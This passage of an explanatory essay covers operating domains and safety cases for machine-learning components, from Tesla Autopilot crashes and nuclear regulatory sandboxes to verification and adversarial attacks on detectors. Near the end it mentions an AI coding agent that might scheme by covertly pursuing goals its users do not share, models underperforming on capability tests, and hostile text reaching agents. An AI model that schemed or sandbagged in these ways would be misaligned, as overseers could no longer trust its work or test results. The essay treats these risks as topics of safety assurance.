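A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing cause. It also criticised the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for not developing a way to check that manufacturers had such safeguards. Tesla had told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise at all times, because the driver decides where to use them.

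If nothing enforces the boundary, m = 1 in the risk sum unless the driver notices and takes over. With the invented figures, the total rises to 0.00051, eight times as high as before. Tesla's position would be defensible if the supervised system were safer than an unassisted driver even outside its stated domain, but then the company could widen the domain and publish the evidence. When a company declares a limit and leaves the driver to enforce it, the safety case covers only some of the conditions in which the product is used.

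NHTSA's later actions focused on keeping drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and added warnings and checks by software update, including extra checks outside controlled-access highways, where drivers could still use the steering function. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It opened another investigation into whether the recall had been adequate.

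In October 2024 the agency began investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. A central question is whether the software detects when its cameras' view has become inadequate and warns the driver in time.

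Road type and visibility need different monitors. A map and satellite positioning can enforce a limit on road type. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, engages only on roads that the company has mapped. But glare can appear within a second on a mapped road, and it blinds the camera that has to detect it.

### Widening in stages

Developers who start with a narrow domain usually intend to widen it. Suppose the SMIRK team wanted to add night, rain, oncoming traffic, town streets and dirty lenses. If they tested every old scenario under every combination of these five conditions, including none of them, the 4,928 pedestrian scenarios would become 157,696. Methods for testing pairs or triples of conditions could reduce this number, subject to the same assumptions as before.

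Widening the domain can also invalidate some of the evidence developers already have. If they retrain the network on night images, they must at least repeat the daylight tests. They could instead keep the old network for daylight and train another for night. The daylight results would then still apply, but the part that chooses between the networks would need a safety argument, particularly for dusk.

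The 2023 nuclear report describes a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone asks for permission. The sandbox examined an AI system that helps to find defects in plant structures and one that controls robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed box for handling radioactive material. ONR and the Environment Agency conclude that when operators move a system to a new phase of operation, they should assume that the earlier training data are inadequate "unless demonstrated otherwise". This puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the reviewer.

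According to the report, this caution is needed because lighting and temperature can differ between the factory and the site, so tests that manufacturers usually run in the factory may have to take place on site. Motors also age, and even small changes in the training data can alter performance significantly.

The regulators recommend deploying AI in phases. Later phases can widen the range of environmental conditions, but the regulators also consider how much authority the system has, how serious a failure would be and whether the system continues to learn. An inspection system could begin by recommending places to inspect, with people making the decisions, and later might decide which inspections to skip. Even if the plant and the images were identical in both phases, a missed defect would be more likely to stay hidden in the second. The participants recommended locking the algorithms and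 controlling any modification, and thought that continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable for safety functions.

Where failure could have serious consequences, the regulators advise assuming for now that the AI component will fail. This sets both a and b to 1 in the risk sum, so the surrounding system has to make failure harmless. For the glovebox, the participants suggested containment strong enough to withstand any force the robot arm could exert. The safety case would then no longer need to show that the arm never strikes the wall hard, but it would still need to cover other hazards, such as damage to the material inside.

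ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) extends this work to reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. The project aimed to support a gradual move from uses with little autonomy and low safety significance to more demanding ones. ONR suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until operators understand the risks better.

The technical findings annexed to the report support narrowing the task as well as the operating conditions. In both uses, a model learns one task from labelled examples and does not learn further in operation. A person can more easily check whether such a model has found a defect in an X-ray image than check a general-purpose generative model. Even for a narrow task, data may be scarce. Good manufacturing leaves few defective welds to learn from, so developers need to decide early whether data from other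 applications or synthetic images are suitable.

After deployment, planned upgrades and unplanned shifts in the data can both invalidate earlier claims. ONR recommends a proportionate assessment of what each change affects, and does not think every change requires complete revalidation. The annex also warns that staff may lose skills as they come to rely on AI. If those staff are the fallback, c gets worse over the years even if the software is unchanged, and a safety case that uses the value of c measured at launch will understate the risk.

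Neither report is a formal regulatory position, and each draws on discussions of only two uses. ONR found no fundamental reason why the 2026 proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether they meet the safety requirements will depend on their detailed design.

### Starting narrow or starting wide

Starting with a narrow domain is practical because developers can finish the work. Borg and colleagues needed a two-year project to cover one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. A team that started with all roads and all weather might never produce a safety case that anyone could check. A narrow service also produces records of how the system behaves in real use, and stopping it after a problem causes less disruption.

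Those records give only limited support for widening the domain. A million hours of driving in daylight give little information about driving in the dark. Developers can run the component at night without letting it control anything and compare its outputs with what a human driver did. This exposes perception errors before they can cause harm, but it cannot fully show what would have happened if the component had been driving.

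There are also good reasons to start with a wide domain. Engineers who plan only for daylight may choose a camera that is useless at night, and then have to replace the sensor, the data and much of the safety case. A wide first description also makes gaps visible, as "rain: high" did for the York stop-sign detector. Varied training data can help even inside a narrow domain. Participants in the 2023 sandbox thought natural variation in the data might make a system more robust, and SMIRK's difficulty with the road worker suggests what can happen without it. A system also leaves a wider domain less often, so it depends less on its monitor and fallback.

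Most arguments for starting wide concern planning and data, while those for starting narrow concern what developers claim and permit, so the two approaches are compatible. A team can analyse hazards, collect data and train the component for the full intended use, but claim safety and allow operation only where the evidence is complete. This costs more at first than narrowing everything, and the team has to check that the extra data do not make the component perform worse inside the permitted domain.

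Whether the permitted domain can start very small depends on its boundary and the fallback outside it. A small start suits the shunting locomotive in Munich, because a yard has physical limits and a locomotive can usually stop safely. It suits an aircraft collision avoidance system much less, because a narrow domain would exclude the difficult encounters in which pilots need the system.

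## Inputs that a short list of parameters does not capture

Suppose a car's camera takes two pictures, each of a stop sign 40 metres away in clear air at 10,000 lux. The detector finds the sign in the first picture, where it stands in front of a hedge, but misses it in the second, where it stands in front of a red and white shop awning. If the parameter list consists of weather, distance and lighting, the two pictures are the same condition.

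A single set of described conditions covers many raw inputs, so success on one input is weak evidence about the others. A greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Most are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list all the versions that a camera could record.

Inputs are easier to specify for collision avoidance than for a camera. As Stefani and colleagues note, the component's domain in collision avoidance defines the neural network's input space, so two encounters with the same listed values give the network the same input. With a camera, the listed values leave most of the image unspecified. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) states a "permissive assumption", under which a domain specification that ignores an attribute permits all values of it. A claim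 about clear air at 40 metres that does not mention awnings therefore also covers scenes with any awning.

Random sampling solves part of the problem. If developers sample pictures within a cell as often as they will occur in use, 2,995 passes still show that the average failure rate there is below 0.001. Differences that the parameters miss matter most when one test stands for a whole cell, or when developers reason from a tested condition to its neighbours. For example, testing a thousand frames of the hedge would not show how the component handles the awning.

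Recorded values can also be too coarse to tell inputs apart. nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, takes its weather data from the station nearest to the car. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) notes that these values stay the same throughout each 20-second scene and that the lowest recorded temperature is 21.7 °C. In its analysis, weather had relatively little influence on pedestrian detection, but this may not hold elsewhere because the data has so little variety.

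Some very small differences between inputs matter. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted photographs by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera might. For about 40% of the test images, this significantly changed the representation that leading models of the time produced. In 11% of cases, it also fooled models designed to resist shifts. The paper's remedy reduced the figure for leading models to below 5%. Newer models may do better, and a changed representation need not mean a wrong answer. Still, no practical list of parameters would distinguish the shifted images from the originals.

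### Filling one condition with many images

Developers can generate many different images for one described condition. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements such as "the component must not accelerate if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane". Each camera image in this example contains 691,200 numbers. Defining "in the same lane" in terms of those numbers is extremely difficult because vehicles, lane markings, curves and light all vary.

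One method generates test images without first defining the inputs by a list of parameters. It labels the training images with terms from the requirements, then uses the images that meet a given condition to adapt a text-to-image model. The adapted model generates new test images, and a simple check of the component's output shows whether it accelerated. Without the adaptation, the model sometimes produced cars driving the wrong way or changed the camera's viewpoint.

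Mozumder and colleagues evaluated the method on 23 requirements and four data sets, and the generated tests revealed faults. However, the images come from a model adapted to the component's training data. If those data contain no signs in front of awnings, the tests may not contain any either.

### The domain people describe and the one the model has

In their position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that there is a fundamental mismatch between human descriptions of a domain and the model's inputs. People describe a domain by the variations they expect to matter, such as road layout and weather. The model receives arrays of numbers, and its failures may depend on other features. Ryan and McDermid warn that relying too much on the human description leads to false confidence and missed safety problems.

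One example is a picture of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. Another is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a test vehicle hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, lost information about the person's path and failed to warn the distracted safety driver.

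These examples support only part of the argument. "Street art" and "person pushing a bicycle" are easy to add to a list once someone has thought of them. The paper includes no experiment to test the stronger claim that a model's failures may correlate with features that have no everyday description.

Familiar conditions still predict errors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) gives examples in which a vehicle detector worked well in clear daylight, missed more vehicles in rain and was least stable at night. Weather and light therefore belong on the list of parameters, although they cannot explain why a detector finds one sign and misses another in the same weather.

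Some mismatch is also hard to avoid. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well, and that the boundaries of a system's domain do not always match the data boundaries that matter to its learned component.

Ryan and McDermid propose to use the human description for the design, then examine the trained model to find out where it works. Engineers would look for safeguards elsewhere in the system to cover the gaps, and would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to deal with it. They would design monitors to detect the gaps found in the model, instead of assuming that fog and rain affect it as they affect people.

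The interrogation is the difficult step because someone has to translate the model's numerical patterns into conditions that safety engineers can use. Retraining may also move the gaps, which would force changes to the safety design. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is.

### Working back from failures

One way to start looking for inputs that the parameters miss is to collect the model's errors and see what they have in common. The tool in *VISLIX* (2025) found 13 groups of errors by a car detector, and experts then tried to name them. They recognised one group as mostly airport scenes, which few engineers would have listed as a parameter beforehand, and another as errors caused by buses. In a third group, the precision was only 0.12, so about seven in eight detections were false.

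The group with the most missed cars came mainly from streets with overlapping cars, and poor labels probably caused the misses. Developers who did not check the cause might have added a parameter when they needed to correct their labels.

Developers can also search for weaknesses along dimensions they chose in advance. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) generates descriptions of the images automatically, then ranks the combinations of attributes with the worst errors. Wrong descriptions can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people in dark clothes and 2% of others, the groups are equally large, and the descriptions get the clothing wrong in a fifth of the images. The apparent miss rates are then 16.4% and 5.6%, so a tenfold difference looks like a threefold one. The method therefore also ranks the combinations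 after correcting for wrong descriptions.

One reply to Ryan and McDermid is that developers can revise the list whenever failures show it is inadequate. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) builds a development process around this idea and demonstrates it on simulated emergency braking for pedestrians. A grammar defines the permitted scenarios, and an evolutionary search looks for ones in which the car fails to brake properly. It found failures involving small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. After each failure, the developers can change the system, the requirement or the stated domain, then search again.

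This improves the list but cannot show that it is complete, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it does. The search varies only what the grammar contains. The grammar already included size, crossing direction and weather, so the demonstration found bad values of known parameters rather than an unknown parameter. Bennaceur and colleagues also treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the domain was too loosely defined, but developers who narrow the domain to exclude such fog still need a way to handle it.

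### Covering the network's internal representation

Developers can also measure how much of the network's internal activity their tests have exercised. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) describes several such measures:

- **Neuron coverage** is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.
- **K-multisection coverage** divides each unit's range of outputs into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
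- **Surprise coverage** compares the activity in each test with the activity that the training data produced, and checks whether the tests span a range of distances from it.

With 300 units and 100 sections each, there are 30,000 sections to reach. One test reaches at most 300 of them, one per unit, so full coverage takes at least 100 tests. The number is manageable because the measure counts each unit's sections separately. For the same reason, the measure, like coverage measured one parameter at a time, gives little information about combinations of activity.

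Other measures use a latent space, a compressed representation of the input with far fewer numbers. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses the last hidden layer of the network under test, since this layer summarises the information behind the network's answer. Two methods in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) train a separate network to compress the images. They divide each latent variable into ranges and apply combinatorial testing to those ranges, so the latent variables replace a written parameter list. Eight latent variables with four ranges each give 448 pairs of ranges to cover.

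Measuring coverage of listed conditions and measuring coverage of a network's internal representations reveal different gaps. A thousand pictures of signs in front of hedges and a thousand with varied backgrounds may fill the same cell on the written list. The varied set will probably produce more varied activity in the network, so an internal measure could distinguish the two. But a reviewer who sees that latent variable 5 has no tests in its top range can't tell whether the missing pictures show snow, murals or something that never occurs, whereas the written list shows directly if nobody tested at night.

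*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* reports that one of the latent-space methods correlates strongly with finding faults, and describes it as a complement to measures of neuron activity. Like other coverage measures, it only helps testers decide where to test. Because the latent space is learned from the training images, it may also have no variable for something those images lack.

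### Proofs through an image generator

To prove something about a camera-based controller, a verifier needs a definition of the images the camera might produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, put a second network, an image generator, in front of the controller, as in the competition's vehicle-distance task. (Sydney Katz, the lead author here, is not the Katz who developed Reluplex.) The two networks together form one function:

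position, heading and two latent variables → image → steering command

In the case study, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures taken along 200 metres of one runway. The two latent variables stand for differences between pictures taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

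They divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the most extreme steering commands that any generated image could cause, and used them to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. By following these steps forward, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches the area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

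The study made several simplifications, which Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) describe in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The original images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, but the controller received 8 by 16 greyscale versions. The researchers replaced the first generator with a smaller network because it was easier to verify. The generator also produced odd images at the edges of its latent range, so they cut the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent space from the proof.

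### The premise about the generator

The safety case now needs the premise that the generator can produce every relevant image. Katz and colleagues tested this by calculating how far each training picture was from the nearest image the generator could make. They acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any picture exactly. So the proof, taken literally, may not cover even the pictures used to train the generator.

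A stronger argument would allow for this distance. If G(s, z) is the image generated for state s and latent values z, the developers would have to show two things:

1. For every state s and every real image o that can occur there, some permitted z brings G(s, z) within a distance r of o.
2. The controller is safe for every image within r of any generated image.

The distances Katz and colleagues measured are evidence for the first statement, but only for pictures from one stretch of runway. Proving the second would be harder than their proof, in which r is zero. They suggest that later work add image noise, other weather and other times of day.

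Verification has since become much more powerful. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a simulated car that must brake before it hits an obstacle. The starting conditions are distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells.

| Images and generator | Similarity to real simulator frames (1 = identical) | Proved safe | Unsafe case found | Unresolved |
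|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, older generator, earlier method | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, older generator, new method | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new generator, new method | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Roughly nine in ten of the unsafe cells are unsafe regardless of the camera, because no controller could stop in time from those starting conditions with the benchmark's maximum braking of 7.93 metres per second squared. These cells make up about 31% of all starting conditions.

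The complete result is for the less realistic generator, which reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. This result took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The colour result took 550 hours, and nearly all of its unresolved cells were ones the verifier had not yet analysed. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator with one that is easier to verify. The original type was more than twice as accurate in their comparison, but the verifier proved only 10 cells for it in about ten hours, compared with 120 for the replacement. Developers who choose a component because it is easy to verify may therefore get a less accurate one.

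In the new generator, each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as lighting, so a reviewer can see which conditions the proof covers. The generator lets these quantities change at every step, 20 times a second, which is cautious because real lighting rarely changes that fast. But it produces only one image for each combination of distance, speed and latent values. It could not produce one image with the hedge and another with the awning at the same values, so it leaves out variation that the verifier would need to consider. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it only on simulated frames, and state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

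### When an attacker chooses the input

An image that makes a component fail but occurs once in a billion frames hardly affects the average failure rate. An attacker who can find and reproduce that image, however, can make the component fail at will. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the share of inputs that cause failures, because no practical system is perfect in the worst case and every application tolerates some risk. This is reasonable when inputs arise by chance, but not when an attacker can choose the worst one available.

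Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Suppose a component has a failure rate of 0.001, and an attacker tries random inputs until one works. The chance of success reaches 95% after 2,995 attempts, and an attacker who learns from each attempt needs fewer. Developers need the same 2,995 tests, all passed, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001, so a component that only just meets this limit offers little protection against someone who can make a few thousand attempts.

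A physical attack can impair a detector without changing any of the listed conditions. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested such an attack on infrastructure-mounted pedestrian detectors, using recordings of people walking 5 to 30 metres away in good and poor light. In good light, the detectors were stable across their effective ranges without the attack. With it, two older detectors mostly stayed below 50% confidence, and a third made only occasional correct detections. Two detectors of other designs did better at close range but also got worse further away. A parameter list with distance and light would not distinguish the pedestrians used in the attack from ordinary ones.

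To cover attacks in the safety case, developers can extend Burton's contract to every change c that the attacker is able to make:

For every input i and every permitted change c: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(c(i)))

The component receives the altered input c(i), but the guarantee refers to the original scene, so a stop sign with a sticker on it must still count as a stop sign. In the statistical version, an input counts as a success only if no permitted change makes the component fail.

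The scope statement has to define which changes by an attacker the safety case covers. It should specify what the attacker can reach (the object, the sensor, the training data or the model itself) and how much they can alter it, for example by covering up to a tenth of a sign with a sticker. It should also state whether they have a copy of the model and how many attempts they can make before someone notices. Another part of the system, such as access control for the model files, needs to protect against attacks beyond these limits.

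*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why safety engineers can overlook this. Safety work aims to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to protect the system from hostile surroundings. Khlaaf treats a threat as a possible kind of hazard, so that a safety assessment can include the results of security analysis.

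### Operating domains for general-purpose models

A language model that accepts any text has no obvious list of operating conditions. Khlaaf argues that its risk can't be evaluated in general because it has too many possible applications. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Her paper, dated March 2023, includes GPT-3 among its examples.

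She proposes an operating domain based on use, with five categories:

- the application, such as law, health or finance
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model
- the vector, meaning the surface through which harm or an attack could arrive, such as sensors, training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and computing power

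Developers would assess the risks of each intended use separately. This makes the hazards more concrete, since a wrong answer has different consequences in a hospital than in a marketing department. Khlaaf leaves estimating the likelihood of each hazard to other work.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) require a description of the "system-in-context", meaning the system to be deployed and its operating environment. They apply this to a fictional company that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants an AI agent to write some of the product code. The safety case covers the risk that the agent schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its users do not share. The company would benefit from building on a safety case for the model itself, but Barrett and colleagues report that developers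 of frontier models do not currently supply one.

Restricting an agent to "writing product code" is narrower than allowing "any task", but it does not limit the inputs the way a speed limit does for a vehicle. The agent may read old code, error messages and documents from outside the company, any of which could contain unusual or hostile text. Whether a restriction limits the inputs depends on what enforces it.

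| Restriction | What it limits | What the safety case must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use: "legal research only" | The stated purpose | What happens when users ignore the terms |
| An instruction to the model to refuse other topics | The model's behaviour, if it complies | That it complies for all inputs, including hostile ones |
| A learned filter that blocks other topics | The inputs, with some errors | The filter's error rate, including under attack |
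| A form with fixed choices and no free text | The inputs | That no other route to the model exists |
| Access for approved staff only | The people who can use it | That staff inputs and the documents they supply are acceptable |
| No permission to release code without review | The consequences of an output | That reviewers catch dangerous code |

Only the fixed form defines a domain comparable to a flight envelope, but it removes much of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model useful. The other measures can still reduce risk, but a safety case that treats the first row as equivalent to the fourth relies on an unenforced limit, like the road limits in Tesla's manual.

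### Arguments that do not need a list of inputs

If developers cannot list the inputs, they can try to show that the model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. For example, if a model cannot write working attack code, no request will make it do so, so the safety case does not need to describe the requests.

The claim that a model cannot do a certain kind of task is weak because it covers every possible input, while the evidence comes from a sample. If a model solves none of 200 such tasks and the attempts are independent, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.5%, but only on similar tasks prompted in the same way. Someone else might succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or further training. The model might also perform below its ability during the tests, so testers need evidence that they have drawn out its best performance.

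Such evidence also becomes outdated when developers improve the model or connect it to new tools. Barrett and colleagues list capability growth during the period of the claim among the challenges to their coding-agent case. A model that fails by a wide margin leaves more room for these uncertainties than one that almost succeeds, so developers should report how close the model came to succeeding.

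A safety case can also avoid listing inputs by limiting the harm the component can do, as with the containment proposed for the nuclear glovebox. A program that can only read a copy of a database cannot damage the original, whatever text it receives, provided the isolation works. The safety case then depends on conventional parts that engineers know how to check. This approach is much less useful when the output is itself the hazard, as with dangerous instructions or bad medical advice, because the harm occurs when a person reads the output and acts on it.
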